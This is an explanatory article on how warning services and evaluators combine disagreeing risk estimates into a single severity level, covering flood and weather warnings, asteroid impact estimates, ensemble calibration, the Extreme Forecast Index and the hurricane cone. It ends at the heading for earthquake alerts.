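# How to report one severity rating when independent risk estimates conflict

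## What does a severity rating say, and when do risk estimates really conflict?

A severity rating is a single colour, number or word on an ordered scale that summarises how serious a risk is. Weather services issue yellow, amber and red warnings, astronomers grade threatening asteroids from 0 to 10 on the Torino Scale, and governments announce terrorism threat levels. A rating is based on at least one risk estimate. A risk estimate states the probability of a harm, its expected size, or both, and comes from one model, person or organisation. Often several estimates disagree, but whoever issues the rating must still publish one level. Evaluators of AI systems, who test a system and report on its risks, have the same problem and a much shorter record of past forecasts to learn from.

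Before anyone picks a severity level, it helps to know what the level means and whether the estimates behind it really conflict, since two different numbers for "the risk of flooding" can both be correct.

### What a rating stands for

Some ratings express likelihood alone. MI5's *Terrorism threat levels* defines each of the five British levels by the chance of an attack, from LOW (highly unlikely) to CRITICAL (highly likely in the near future). The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre raised the level to SEVERE on 30 April 2026, meaning that an attack was highly likely (*UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE*, 2026). The level did not indicate how many people an attack might hurt.

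The Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives each software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10 that leaves out likelihood. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the guide to scores in the US National Vulnerability Database, states that the system "is not a measure of risk". The database scores only the innate characteristics of a flaw, so a flaw can score near 10 while nobody is exploiting it. If a vendor announces a flaw but withholds all the details, the database assumes the worst case and assigns 10.0, so the highest score can reflect either a severe flaw or missing information.

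A third kind of scale grades the strength of the evidence. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains a cancer classification that puts a substance in Group 1 when there is convincing evidence that it causes cancer in humans, and in Group 2A when the evidence is suggestive but not definitive. Processed meat is in Group 1 and red meat is in Group 2A. The groups don't indicate how likely a person is to develop cancer at a given level of consumption, so a substance with a tiny, well-proven effect can rank above one with a large effect that few people have studied.

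Flood and weather warnings mix likelihood with harm. The user guide to the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, a daily forecast for emergency planners in England and Wales, sets out a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of impact. In the April 2026 version of the grid, yellow filled five of the sixteen cells and red only one. A yellow area could face any of these:

- a medium likelihood of minor flooding, which forecasters predict quite often
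- a low likelihood of significant flooding
- a very low likelihood of severe flooding, which they predict rarely and often many days ahead.

The guide tells users to look at the combination rather than the colour, because each combination might call for a different response. The Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* gives similar advice, since many yellow warnings mean that moderate disruption is likely, while others mean that something much worse is possible but far less certain. British agencies also used their grids differently. *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* (Lattimore, Millard and colleagues, 2026) cites Storm Bert as one of the events that showed the need for consistent messages, and the agencies introduced a common grid in October 2026.

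Most of the public never sees the grid, since news reports and apps typically show the colour alone. In *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023) showed wind warnings to 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and the Humber. Some saw only the colour, some also saw a text description of likelihood and impact, and some saw the colour, the text and the grid. Of the 184 people who saw colours alone, 26% reported more concern about a yellow warning than about an amber one. Among people who read the text, an amber warning of probable, moderate impacts drew an average concern of 51 out of 100, and an amber warning of unlikely, high impacts drew 46. With the grid added, the figures were 61 and 54. These gaps are modest and come from an online survey about imaginary warnings. Still, people given the extra information were, on average,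 more concerned about one amber warning than the other, a distinction that people shown only the colour had no way to make.

### The basic terms

Probability is how likely an event is, expressed as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Likelihood means the same thing here, though official scales often use words such as "possible" or "expected" instead of numbers. Checking whether probabilities were right takes many days of forecasts and outcomes, because on any single day a river may flood after a 1% forecast or stay in its banks after a 40% one. If a service is well calibrated, floods follow about 40% of its 40% forecasts.

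Strictly, severity is the size of the harm if the event happens, which flood forecasters call impact. Risk combines severity with likelihood, most simply by multiplying them. A 1% chance of losing £10 million and a 50% chance of losing £200,000 both give an expected loss of £100,000, which is roughly why a grid can give such different situations the same colour. The term "severity rating" is well established but unfortunate, because the rating may reflect much besides severity.

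Confidence is how well founded a probability is. Two forecasters may both say 10%, one after studying decades of similar storms and the other because the gauges have failed and 10% is the usual figure for the season. They give the same likelihood with different confidence. Forecasters do not always keep the two terms separate. The Flood Forecasting Centre uses confidence to qualify a forecast, whereas the Met Office's *How are weather warnings categorised* describes the likelihood half of a warning as the forecasters' level of confidence. Wimberley (2024), in *Messaging Forecast Confidence*, a talk from a US National Weather Service office, calls rain chances an expression of confidence. He adds that a percentage for the next 12 hours or so often represents the share of the area that will get rain, or the actual probability of rain, while a percentage for later periods reflects confidence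 more. The public reads both kinds of percentage the same way.

A threshold is the value at which a rating moves up a level or somebody acts. It may be a physical quantity, such as Wimberley's example of a heat index of 105°F, at which one weather service partner sees medical calls rise sharply. It may also be a probability, such as "issue a red warning at 30%".

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same event, made by running one model many times or by running several models. According to Wimberley, the models differ because they make different assumptions about the atmosphere, use different data and resolve weather at different levels of detail. The probability of an event is the share of forecasts that predict it, so if 8 of 12 forecasts reach 105°F, the probability of reaching it is 67%.

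Spread is how far apart the forecasts in an ensemble are, usually measured by their standard deviation. Suppose five model runs put a river's peak at 3.0, 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0 metres. The mean is 4.0 metres and the standard deviation is about 0.7 metres. If the banks hold up to 4.2 metres, two of the five runs produce a flood, which gives a probability of 40%. If the mean were the same but the spread much smaller, there might be no floods in any of the runs.

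### Three forecasts for one town

Three services forecast whether a river will flood a town tomorrow. They put the chance at 1%, 10% and 40%. The town publishes a rating on a four-level scale. In this example, every flood does the same damage, so the rating depends only on probability.

| Level | Chance of a flood tomorrow | Service whose estimate falls here |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 5% | the 1% service |
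| Moderate | 5% to below 15% | the 10% service |
| High | 15% to below 30% | none |
| Severe | 30% or more | the 40% service |

Whether this apparent contradiction is real depends on why the numbers differ. There are four common reasons.

Risk estimates can differ because the services have different evidence. The 40% service may have a reading from an upstream gauge that the others have not received. New evidence can change an estimate quickly, as it did for asteroid 2024 YR4, which was discovered in December 2024 and for some weeks seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth in 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell below 1% two days later, as further observations narrowed the orbit. Without their dates, the two figures would have looked like a disagreement, when the second was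 simply based on newer observations. A radar specialist told Borzych that the Arecibo telescope, had it not collapsed, would probably have ruled out the danger early on. When estimates differ because of evidence, the services can often resolve the difference by sharing it.

**Different models of the same evidence.** Centres at NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), and an Italian group called NEODyS, calculated the asteroid's chance of impact from the same pool of telescope observations but evaluated them differently. Their initial results were around 0.05% and within 20% of one another in relative terms, but the difference was enough for the two European centres to put the asteroid at level 1 on the Torino Scale while NASA left it at 0. Later in January the estimates were 0.5% for NASA, 0.99% for ESA and 0.89% for NEODyS. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) records that the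 centres met to trace the differences and discussed the weight each gave to particular observations, the outliers each rejected and errors in timing. Evidence and model are not completely separate here, since a centre that rejects an observation ends up with slightly different evidence.

**Estimates can differ because they define the event or period differently.** The service reporting 1% might mean water in the high street, and the one reporting 40% might mean water anywhere in the parish. Differences in period cause even more trouble. A planning table in *Flood Risk Assessment* (2024) classes land as "High Probability" if rivers have a 1% or greater chance of flooding it in a year. On the town's scale, a 1% chance of a flood tomorrow is low. Both labels are reasonable. If each year or day is independent of the others, a 1% annual chance gives about a 26% chance of at least one flood in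 thirty years (1 − 0.99³⁰), while a 1% daily chance gives about a 97% chance in a single year.

Risk estimates can also differ because they describe different scenarios. The Flood Forecasting Centre presents a "reasonable worst case", the upper range of what its forecasters think may occur, and warns that real events will often be milder. A service that described the middle of the range would make the same river seem less dangerous.

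Readers can also supply their own definitions. Before the 1997 flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, the US National Weather Service issued its outlook as just two river levels. The National Academies' *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* reports that residents interpreted these in different ways, and most did not realise that a much higher flood was possible. The crest was within the expected error for such a forecast, but nobody had published that error.

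People who agree on a probability can still rate it differently because they tolerate different amounts of harm. Suppose everyone accepts a 10% chance of flooding. A hospital beside the river may want to move patients at that figure, while a farmer leaves the cattle where they are until it reaches 30%. If each writes a severity scale, 10% will be "high" on the hospital's and "low" on the farmer's, and more river data won't resolve the difference. The vulnerability database makes a similar choice when it scores undisclosed flaws at 10.0, accepting false alarms to avoid missing something serious. The National Academies raised a related complaint about US seasonal forecasts, whose maps use preset thresholds and so keep users from getting the information that may matter most to them. They recommended publishing the full range of probabilities so that users can find the chance of passing any threshold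 they care about.

Forecasters disagree about the probability of the same event only when they differ in their evidence or models. A pooling rule, the formula that combines several estimates into one, requires estimates of the same event. Averaging a 1% chance per year with a 40% chance tomorrow, for example, doesn't give the probability of anything. Differences over how much harm is tolerable need a decision about where to set the thresholds, which is more the town's job than the forecasters'.

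### When are estimates independent?

Three estimates are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Full independence requires separate data, separate methods and uncorrelated errors, and estimates from different organisations do not necessarily meet these conditions. In January 2025, ESA (2025) gave a 1.2% chance of impact for 2024 YR4 and called the NASA and NEODyS results "independent estimates". The three centres did separate calculations, but they used shared observations and compared their data and reasoning as they worked. A bias in an important telescope's measurements could have shifted all three results in the same direction. Farnocchia says that having many observers helped the centres avoid chasing the biases of a single station.

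The centres also agreed, on 23 January, that small differences between their estimates were acceptable but that all three should cross 1% at the same time. At 1%, an asteroid of that size moved to level 3 on the Torino Scale, and NASA had to notify other agencies. All three estimates crossed 1% on 27 January. Because this agreement reflects coordination as well as convergence, it would be a mistake to count it as three separate confirmations. The estimates still differed slightly on 18 February, when NASA's figure was 3.1% and ESA (2025) reported 2.8%.

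If all three river services start from the same rainfall forecast, an error in it will affect all three estimates, no matter how different their river models are. But two teams in the same organisation could produce fairly independent estimates if they used separate gauges and unrelated methods.

Assume that none of the easy explanations accounts for the town's conflicting estimates. The services are all assessing the same river, streets and day, and the town has already fixed its scale. Their estimates are still 1%, 10% and 40%, and nobody has yet worked out how much data they share. The duty officer has to decide what to tell residents tonight. The officer could publish "low", "moderate" or "severe", each of which one service's estimate supports. Some pooling rules would produce "high", which no service's estimate supports. The officer could also publish a range or all three numbers.

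## What does ensemble spread tell a weather forecaster?

Each of the three services forecasting the town's river could have reached its percentage by running a forecast many times and counting the runs that end in a flood. The spread among those runs indicates the size of the error to expect, but only under fairly strict conditions. Weather forecasters know a lot about when the spread is a poor guide to the error, mostly because they can compare thousands of old ensembles with the weather that followed.

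### How forecasters make an ensemble

Small errors in the description of today's atmosphere grow quickly, so a single forecast for next week gives little idea of how wrong it might be. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, and its US counterpart began running ensembles routinely in 1992, according to Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble works roughly like this:

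1. Forecasters combine observations with a recent forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. The estimate is imperfect, since instruments make errors and large areas have few of them.
2. They perturb the starting conditions. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe two sources of perturbations. One is a set of alternative estimates of the present state, and the other is "singular vectors", small changes that forecasters choose because they grow fast.
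3. They perturb the model physics. The model's grid squares are about 9 km wide, too coarse for individual clouds, so it relies on approximate formulas for what clouds do. Random changes to the output of these formulas represent the errors that the approximations cause.
4. They run the model 50 times with different perturbations and once without any, up to 15 days ahead.
5. They count outcomes to get probabilities.

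An ensemble of 50 runs can only give probabilities in steps of 2%. If the true chance of a flood is 1%, there is a 60% chance that none of the runs will contain one (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60). Chance can also change the rating, even if the ensemble is otherwise perfect. When the true probability is 10%, which is "moderate" on the town's scale, the count from 50 runs gives a different rating about 23% of the time. More runs would reduce this problem.

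Extra runs take little computing power with AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another. Kocsis and Baran put the energy use of ECMWF's AI model at about a thousandth of the physics model's. ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, has been operational since July 2025 and also has 50 perturbed members. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains that all the members use the same algorithms, and that their spread comes only from perturbed starting conditions and random noise that the system injects into the model.

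Both of these are single-model ensembles. Their members differ in their perturbations but share any fault in the model. A multi-model ensemble combines runs from several models, so its spread includes both the spread within each model and the differences between models. Suppose a forecaster combines equal numbers of runs from model A, which average 18°C, and model B, which average 22°C, each with a spread (standard deviation) of 1°C. The variance, or the square of the spread, is 1 within each model, and the gap between the models adds 4. The combined spread is √5, or about 2.2°C. Someone with only model A would see a spread of 1°C and have no sign that another reasonable model's forecast is 4°C warmer.

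Using several models helps only if they differ in the right ways. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents FGN, a Google DeepMind system that combines four AI models, each supplying 14 of the 56 ensemble members. The team trained the same design four times from different random starting values, so the ensemble captures chance differences in training. One model produced unstable forecasts during development, and the team retrained it. But all four models learned from the same data, so a fault in the data would probably affect them all. ECMWF's physics and AI ensembles are also less independent than they look, because the AI model learns from the physics system's estimates of the atmosphere and takes its starting conditions from them.

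### The spread–error relation

For a calibrated, unbiased ensemble of M members, there is an exact relation between spread and error:

mean squared error of the ensemble mean = (1 + 1/M) × average ensemble variance

Both sides of the formula are averages over many forecasts. If the ensemble is good, the true temperature on any day behaves like one more member, drawn from the same distribution as the others, with variance σ². The squared difference between the true temperature and the centre of that distribution therefore averages σ². The ensemble mean also differs from the centre, because it is calculated from only M members, and the square of that difference averages σ²/M. The two differences are independent, so the average squared error of the ensemble mean is σ² + σ²/M.

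With 50 members and a spread of 2°C, the average variance is 4 and the mean squared error is 1.02 × 4 = 4.08, which gives a typical error of 2.02°C. With 10 members it would be 2.10°C. The correction for ensemble size is small, so for most purposes spread and error should match. Forecasters often divide spread by error and hope for a ratio near 1. A ratio below 1 indicates an ensemble that is too narrow, or under-dispersive, and a ratio above 1 indicates one that is too wide, or over-dispersive.

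The formula uses the average of the variances, so if half the days have a spread of 1°C and half have 3°C, the matching figure is √5 ≈ 2.2°C, not the average spread of 2°C. The forecaster also needs to subtract the variance of the measurement error from the mean squared error before making the comparison. If a thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5°C, a perfect ensemble with a spread of 2°C will have a mean squared error of 4.33 against the thermometer's readings, of which 0.25 is measurement error.

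A spread of 2°C describes the distribution of likely errors, not the error on one day. If errors follow a bell curve, the ensemble mean will be within 1°C of the truth on about 38% of such days and more than 4°C off on about 5%. A forecaster who sees an error of 0.2°C on one of those days has learned almost nothing about whether the spread was right.

The spread is still useful on the day because it separates safer forecasts from riskier ones. With a calibrated ensemble, the chance of an error of more than 5°C is about 1.3% when the spread is 2°C and about 22% when it is 4°C. Someone deciding whether to grit the roads would want to know which spread applies, even if the ensemble mean is the same in both cases.

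### Three ways for spread to mislead

An ensemble's spread may be too small. Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting*, built an AI model that forecasts rain up to 100 minutes ahead from radar images. They tested it on 8,096 sequences of US storms, with 16 members in each forecast. The spread was about 0.43 of the error at every lead time, so typical errors were 2.3 times as large as the ensemble implied. The model still beat the strongest earlier model on 18 of 24 scores, with the largest gains for heavy rain. Its spread also grew with lead time, as it should, so it did indicate which forecasts were less certain.

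A ratio like that can change a warning. Suppose the ensemble mean puts the town's river 1 metre below the top of its banks, and the actual errors of such forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 metre. If those errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a flood is 16%, which the town would rate "high". An ensemble with a spread of 0.43 metres would put the chance at 1%, which is "low". The town's 1% service and a service with a higher estimate could therefore have the same central forecast and differ only in spread. Running the narrow model 500 times instead of 50 would not help, because the extra runs would come from the same narrow distribution.

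Bias that all the members share is harder to spot when the forecast is made. If every member runs 3°C too cold, the spread is unaffected and the forecast looks as confident as ever. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes an example from the heatwave in France on 30 April 2025. ECMWF's physics ensemble put temperatures too low even a day ahead, as it did in similar conditions during that spring and early summer. The AI ensemble was closer, so comparing the two would have alerted forecasters to a bias that the physics ensemble's spread could not show. During Storm Hans in the Alps two weeks earlier, though, both ensembles predicted too little rain, so comparing them would not have revealed the full error. Both still showed early that something extreme was possible.

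Over a long record, shared bias lowers the spread–error ratio, but a forecaster could easily mistake it for too little spread. If the ensemble of 50 with a spread of 2°C is 3°C too cold every day, the mean squared error rises from 4.08 to 13.08, and the typical error from 2.0 to 3.6°C. The ratio falls to about 0.55, and the forecaster might widen the ensemble when the right fix is to add 3°C to every member.

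The third problem is that widening the ensemble would make the ratio look fine. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, tested this by simulating 100,000 forecasts of 50 members each, with known faults built in. They measured the faults relative to the normal variability of the weather. If temperatures at some place usually vary with a standard deviation of 5°C, the forecasts in their first experiment were 1.5°C too cold, and the members were slightly too variable. The two faults cancelled exactly in the spread–error relation, so the ensemble passed, even though warm events happened more often than it predicted. Dirkson and Buehner point out that this could happen in a real system if somebody inflated the spread to allow for a bias. Removing the average bias before comparing spread with error would reveal the excess spread.

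### What a rank histogram can and cannot show

Forecasters also commonly check an ensemble by sorting its members from lowest to highest and noting where the observed value falls. With 50 members, there are 51 possible positions, from below all of them to above all of them. If the observed value behaves like one more member, each position should come up equally often, about 2% of the time. A chart of how often each position occurs over many forecasts is called a rank histogram, and it should be flat for a calibrated ensemble.

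The shape of a histogram that isn't flat suggests what is wrong with the ensemble. When an ensemble is too narrow, the observation often lands outside it, which makes the histogram U-shaped. An ensemble that is too wide gives a dome, with most observations in the middle. Bias gives a slope. The rainfall model of Nagashima and colleagues had a U-shaped histogram that was taller on the right, which means that the observed rain was above all 16 members more often than it was below them all. The model also predicted too little heavy rain. At the two highest thresholds, the total area of heavy rain in single runs was only about 35% and 20% as large as the area observed. Some of the gap between spread and error may therefore be bias, which widening the ensemble alone would not correct.

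A flat histogram is weaker evidence than it seems. In Dirkson and Buehner's second experiment, the forecasts had no average bias, but each member swung too far from normal, with twice the standard deviation of the real weather. Dirkson and Buehner chose the other settings so that the faults balanced, which made the spread match the error and the histogram flat. The ensemble was still badly wrong whenever it predicted something unusual. With their settings and a normal variability of 5°C, when the members averaged 10°C above normal, the weather that followed would average about 5.4°C above normal.

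The histogram stayed flat because it adds all the days together. When the ensemble was very warm, the true temperature fell among its coolest members, and when the ensemble was very cold, the true temperature fell among its warmest. On the remaining days it fell in the other positions, so every position came up equally often overall. However, a forecaster who knew about the fault could have guessed which part of the ensemble the true temperature would fall in on a given day.

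The third experiment had the opposite fault. Its members varied too little, and when they averaged 5°C above normal, the true temperature averaged about 7°C above. The histogram and the spread–error relation were again perfect. These faults are serious for a warning service because the errors are largest for extreme weather. The second ensemble predicted extreme warmth far too often and the third too rarely.

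Misreading these checks can also make a forecast worse. Dirkson and Buehner reran an example from earlier research in which members again had twice the proper variability. On the same 5°C scale, the spread was about 3.2°C and the error about 5.0°C, and the histogram was U-shaped. The ensemble had too much spread, even though these results usually indicate too little. The correct repair was to halve every member's distance from normal, which cut both the spread and the error to 1.6°C. When they instead added random noise until the spread equalled the error, the histogram became flat but the forecast was no more accurate than before.

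The researchers chose the faults in these simulations, so the results prove that a flat histogram can hide a bad ensemble but don't show how often it does. Dirkson and Buehner found a real case in five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble over two summer months. In a large part of the southeastern United States, the members varied too much. After the researchers removed the average bias, the spread matched the error and the histogram was roughly flat, but the ensemble still predicted unusually high temperatures too often. This shows that the problem exists outside simulations, although the case covers only one region in one season and they judged the forecasts against the same centre's estimate of the weather.

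A reliability diagram revealed the faults in all of these cases. To make one, a forecaster groups past forecasts by the probability they gave to some event, such as a temperature above 35°C, and plots how often the event followed. The diagram tests calibration at the threshold where a warning would start, which is the most important test for a severity rating, but rare events take a long time to accumulate. Dirkson and Buehner also recommend three checks instead of the single comparison of spread with error: whether forecasts have the right average, whether they vary as much as the real weather, and whether members resemble the truth as closely as they resemble one another.

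### Do AI weather ensembles have the right spread?

Results on the spread of ECMWF's AI ensemble appear to conflict. ECMWF's own researchers find the spread too wide. In the 2024 tests by Lang and colleagues, it exceeded the error outside the tropics for a range of variables, most visibly for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up. Lang and Magnusson reported the same fault in the operational version for a range of variables above the surface. They think the likely cause is that the AI ensemble uses the same starting perturbations as the physics ensemble, which ECMWF tuned for a model with larger errors. The AI model may not need such large perturbations. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* illustrates the excess spread with temperature at about 1.5 km, from day 2 to day 8. These sources give graphs and descriptions, but no ratio of spread to error.

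Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*. They compared ensembles from 112 start times in 2023 and 2024, using 10 members of each ensemble, and averaged the spread–error ratio at individual locations over seven variables, including temperature, wind and humidity.

| Ensemble | Ratio at 5 days | Ratio at 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's AI ensemble | 0.82 | 0.84 |
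| FourCastNet 3, an AI ensemble from NVIDIA | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| ECMWF's physics ensemble | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| ECMWF's single-forecast AI model, with random changes to its internal weights | 0.98 | 1.11 |

A spread-to-error ratio of 0.82 means that errors are about 22% larger than the spread. But Adamov and colleagues started all the members of each AI ensemble from one shared estimate of the atmosphere, so the spread came only from noise inside the model. The operational version also perturbs the starting conditions, so the figures in the table don't measure the calibration of the forecasts that ECMWF issues. The two sets of results are compatible because the AI ensemble is too narrow without perturbed starting conditions and too wide, at least high in the atmosphere, with perturbations designed for another model.

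The ensemble in the last row of the table shows why choosing an ensemble by its ratio is risky. Its local spread was closest to the ideal at 5 days, but its forecasts scored worse overall than those of ECMWF's purpose-built AI ensemble. Its spread was also badly off for averages over the whole forecast area, where the ratio at 10 days was about 2.5. Each member kept one set of altered weights for the entire forecast, which shifted its whole map in the same direction. At a single place, these shifts looked like reasonable variety between members, but averaging over the map cancelled the local differences and left the shifts. A council interested in one river and a national agency interested in total rainfall could therefore rightly disagree about whether the same ensemble's spread is good.

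Near the ground, the operational AI ensemble looks too narrow even with its perturbed starting conditions. Kocsis and Baran compared both of ECMWF's operational ensembles with wind measurements from 9,246 weather stations between 13 September and 30 November 2025. About 96% of observations should fall within the range of a calibrated 50-member ensemble. Far fewer did for both ensembles, whose histograms were strongly U-shaped, and the AI ensemble was consistently worse. Both improved at longer lead times as their spread grew. Some of the shortfall probably arises because a forecast for a grid square many kilometres wide can't capture the gusts and shelter around one mast. The AI model's grid spacing of about 30 km may also explain some of its disadvantage. The study covers one variable and less than three months.

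Google DeepMind reported better results for FGN. Alet and colleagues tested it on weather from 2023 and found a ratio "very close to 1" at all lead times for the variables they plotted. GenCast, an earlier DeepMind ensemble that Google runs operationally, was slightly less well calibrated for the first five to seven days. DeepMind ran this test on its own model and used ECMWF's estimates of the atmosphere as the truth. Kocsis and Baran used station measurements, which are a harsher standard, so we can't conclude from the two studies that FGN would have done better on the same winds.

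ECMWF's findings may also be out of date, because on 12 May 2026 it replaced the first version of its AI ensemble with one trained towards a different objective. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes the upgrade's new variables and fewer artefacts but gives no figures for spread. On the evidence from 2025 and 2026, how well an AI ensemble is calibrated depends on the variable, the height, the starting conditions and what counts as the truth, so it would be wrong to describe AI ensembles in general as overconfident or as well calibrated.

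Forecasters can correct the raw spread. Kocsis and Baran used statistical methods to compare each ensemble's previous 60 days of forecasts with the winds that followed, and then to adjust the centre and width of each new forecast. Before correction, both ensembles scored worse than a simple forecast made from the last 50 wind readings at each station. Afterwards, they beat it significantly for up to 11 days ahead, and most of the difference between the AI and physics ensembles disappeared. The U shape shrank considerably but did not vanish. Sixty days is enough because every station records the wind every day. The town's services could correct their forecasts of ordinary water levels in the same way, but the river may flood once in ten years, so they would have very few floods for checking the probabilities that the officer needs.

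## How do alert systems turn disagreeing forecasts into one level?

Other warning services regularly face the duty officer's problem, and most use a fixed rule to turn their forecasts into a single result. These rules vary widely across six established systems for weather, hurricanes, earthquakes, asteroids and software flaws. Some systems let readers see that the forecasts disagreed, while others remove the disagreement before publication or never calculate it.

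### The Met Office warning matrix

Met Office forecasters mark one cell on their grid of likelihood and impact, and that cell sets the warning's colour. The Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?* lists examples of moderate, significant and extreme impacts for each type of weather.

Every published warning includes the grid, under "Further Details", with the chosen cell marked, so readers can see which combination led to a yellow or amber warning. Farrow (2025), in *What do Amber, Yellow and Red weather warnings mean*, describes the colour, the grid and the accompanying text as parts of one warning.

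One marked cell can't show a disagreement about likelihood, though. Suppose two models both give a 40% chance of significant disruption from a storm. For another storm, one model gives 5% and the other 75%, and a forecaster who trusts them equally also arrives at 40%. Both warnings get the same colour and mark, but the second is much more likely to change, because tomorrow's runs may well bring the two models together near the low or high estimate. An emergency planner would want to know that before calling in extra staff, but only the written part of the warning could explain it.

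A single mark also leaves out most of the possible outcomes. A storm might have a 60% chance of causing moderate disruption and a 10% chance of causing extreme disruption, which belong in different cells. Whichever one the forecasters mark, the grid doesn't show the other. (Risk matrices have more general faults too, which come from the way they combine likelihood with impact.)

The town could use a grid like this, but someone would still have to reconcile the estimates of 1%, 10% and 40% before marking a cell.

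### ECMWF's Extreme Forecast Index

An ensemble of 50 runs produces numbers for every place, variable and day, far more than a forecaster can read. In *Recent developments in extreme weather forecasting*, Zsótér proposes summarising them by scaling the ensemble against the model's own climate. ECMWF builds this climate by running the model for dates in past years. According to ECMWF's *EFI and SOT 2 metre temperature over Extended range* (2025), the comparison is specific to the location, time of year and forecast lead time.

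One reason to compare a forecast with what the model usually produces, instead of with real weather records, is that forecasters don't always know what is typical for a model, according to UCAR's training guide *Extreme Forecast Index and Shift of Tails*. The comparison also cancels any steady bias. If the model is always 3°C too cold in some valley, the forecast and the model climate are both 3°C too cold, so the forecast's position within that climate is still right. The comparison would not fully cancel a bias that appears only in certain conditions, like the one that affected ECMWF's physics ensemble in the French heat of April 2025.

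The index is:

EFI = (2/π) ∫₀¹ [p − F(p)] / √(p(1 − p)) dp

Here p is a quantile of the model climate, from 0 (the lowest value) to 1 (the highest). ECMWF (2015) defines F(p) as the proportion of ensemble members below the p quantile. On an ordinary day, about 90% of members are below the climate's 90th percentile, so p − F(p) is about zero. If only 30% are below it, the difference is 0.6, and the forecast is unusually warm, wet or windy. The square root gives the tails more weight, so the same difference counts about five times as much at the 99th percentile as at the median. The factor 2/π keeps the result between −1 and +1.

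A little algebra makes the index easier to interpret. F(p) is an average over the members, so the whole index is too. A member at quantile q of the model climate contributes (4/π) × arcsin(√q) − 1, which gives these values:

| Position of a member in the model climate | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|
| Median | 0 |
| 85th percentile | 0.49 |
| 90th percentile | 0.59 |
| 99th percentile | 0.87 |
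| At or above the highest value | 1 |

ECMWF's *Extreme forecast index* offers a rule of thumb based on experience. Values between 0.5 and 0.8 generally mean unusual weather is likely, and values above 0.8 usually mean very unusual or extreme weather is likely. The same thresholds apply to negative values, such as those for extreme cold.

Because the index is an average, very different ensembles can have the same value. The index is about 0.5 if all 50 members are close to the 85th percentile, and also 0.5 if 25 members are at the median and the other 25 are hotter than anything in the model climate. In the first case the members agree on a fairly warm day. In the second they are split evenly between a normal day and a record, and a health service might want to prepare for the record.

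ECMWF acknowledges that the index also doesn't measure how far a member goes beyond the climate's extreme. If the hottest value in the model climate is 38°C, members forecasting 38°C and 44°C both contribute 1. ECMWF therefore publishes a companion index, Shift of Tails, which compares the tail of the ensemble with the tail of the model climate. It would distinguish the two ensembles above, because only the split one has members in the extreme tail.

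A high value of either index for the town would mean unusually heavy rain for the place and season. Neither index measures harm or gives the probability of a particular event, so someone would still have to work out whether the river would flood.

### The US hurricane cone

When a hurricane threatens, the US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone that widens along the storm's expected path. The cone isn't a level on a scale, but millions of people use it as a single statement of where the danger lies. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains how it works:

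1. Forecasters issue one official track for the centre of the storm, with positions up to five days ahead.
2. The center collects the errors of its official forecasts over the previous five years (2021–2025 for the 2026 season).
3. For each lead time, it finds the radius of a circle that would have contained two-thirds of those errors.
4. It places the circles along the official track and draws a line around them.

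In the Atlantic in 2026, the circles that form the forecast cone have a radius of 25 nautical miles at 12 hours, 95 at three days and 200, or about 370 km, at five days. These radii are the same for every Atlantic storm of the season. Whether all of today's models forecast a track to Tampa or half of them forecast one to Texas, the circles are the same size. Disagreement between models can affect where forecasters put the official track, but not the width of the cone. PreventionWeb says the width does not depend on how well or poorly behaved a particular storm might be.

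The two-thirds figure is an average over easy and hard storms, and the cone doesn't show which kind people are facing. The difference can be large. Suppose that track errors usually follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction. If a storm is harder to predict than usual, with typical errors 1.5 times as large, its centre will be inside any given circle about 39% of the time instead of 67%. For an easier storm, with errors half the usual size, the figure is about 99%.

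Even an average storm's centre should fall outside any given circle in the cone a third of the time. Robbie Berg, a meteorologist at the National Hurricane Center, told PreventionWeb that people were surprised when a hurricane moved outside the cone. Researchers have run experiments on how people read the cone.

For 2026, the National Hurricane Center shrank the circles that form its Atlantic forecast cone by 4–8% at most lead times, with the five-day radius falling from 213 to 200 nautical miles. The circles shrank because forecasts from 2021 to 2025 were more accurate than those from 2020 to 2024, which doesn't mean that the storms of 2026 are easier to predict. After two seasons of trials, the standard map now also marks inland hurricane and tropical storm warnings.

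Since 2007, the cone's radius has been set to contain two-thirds of past errors; before that, it was the average error over ten years. In 2026 the center began testing a more substantial change, a cone that contains 90% of past errors and uses ellipses instead of circles. The ellipses separate errors in the storm's speed, which put it ahead of or behind the forecast, from errors to the left or right of the track. Fewer storms should leave the experimental cone, but its size will still depend on errors from the past five years, not on how far apart today's forecasts are.

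The same agency treats uncertainty differently in its storm surge graphic. For each stretch of coast, the graphic shows a range for the height the water could reach, and the highest value in the range sets the colour. Forecasts of 1–4 feet and 3–4 feet would therefore get the same colour, although the printed ranges would show that the first is much less certain. Unlike with the cone, the graphic's colour is based on a cautious value and people can still see the range.

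### PAGER earthquake alerts

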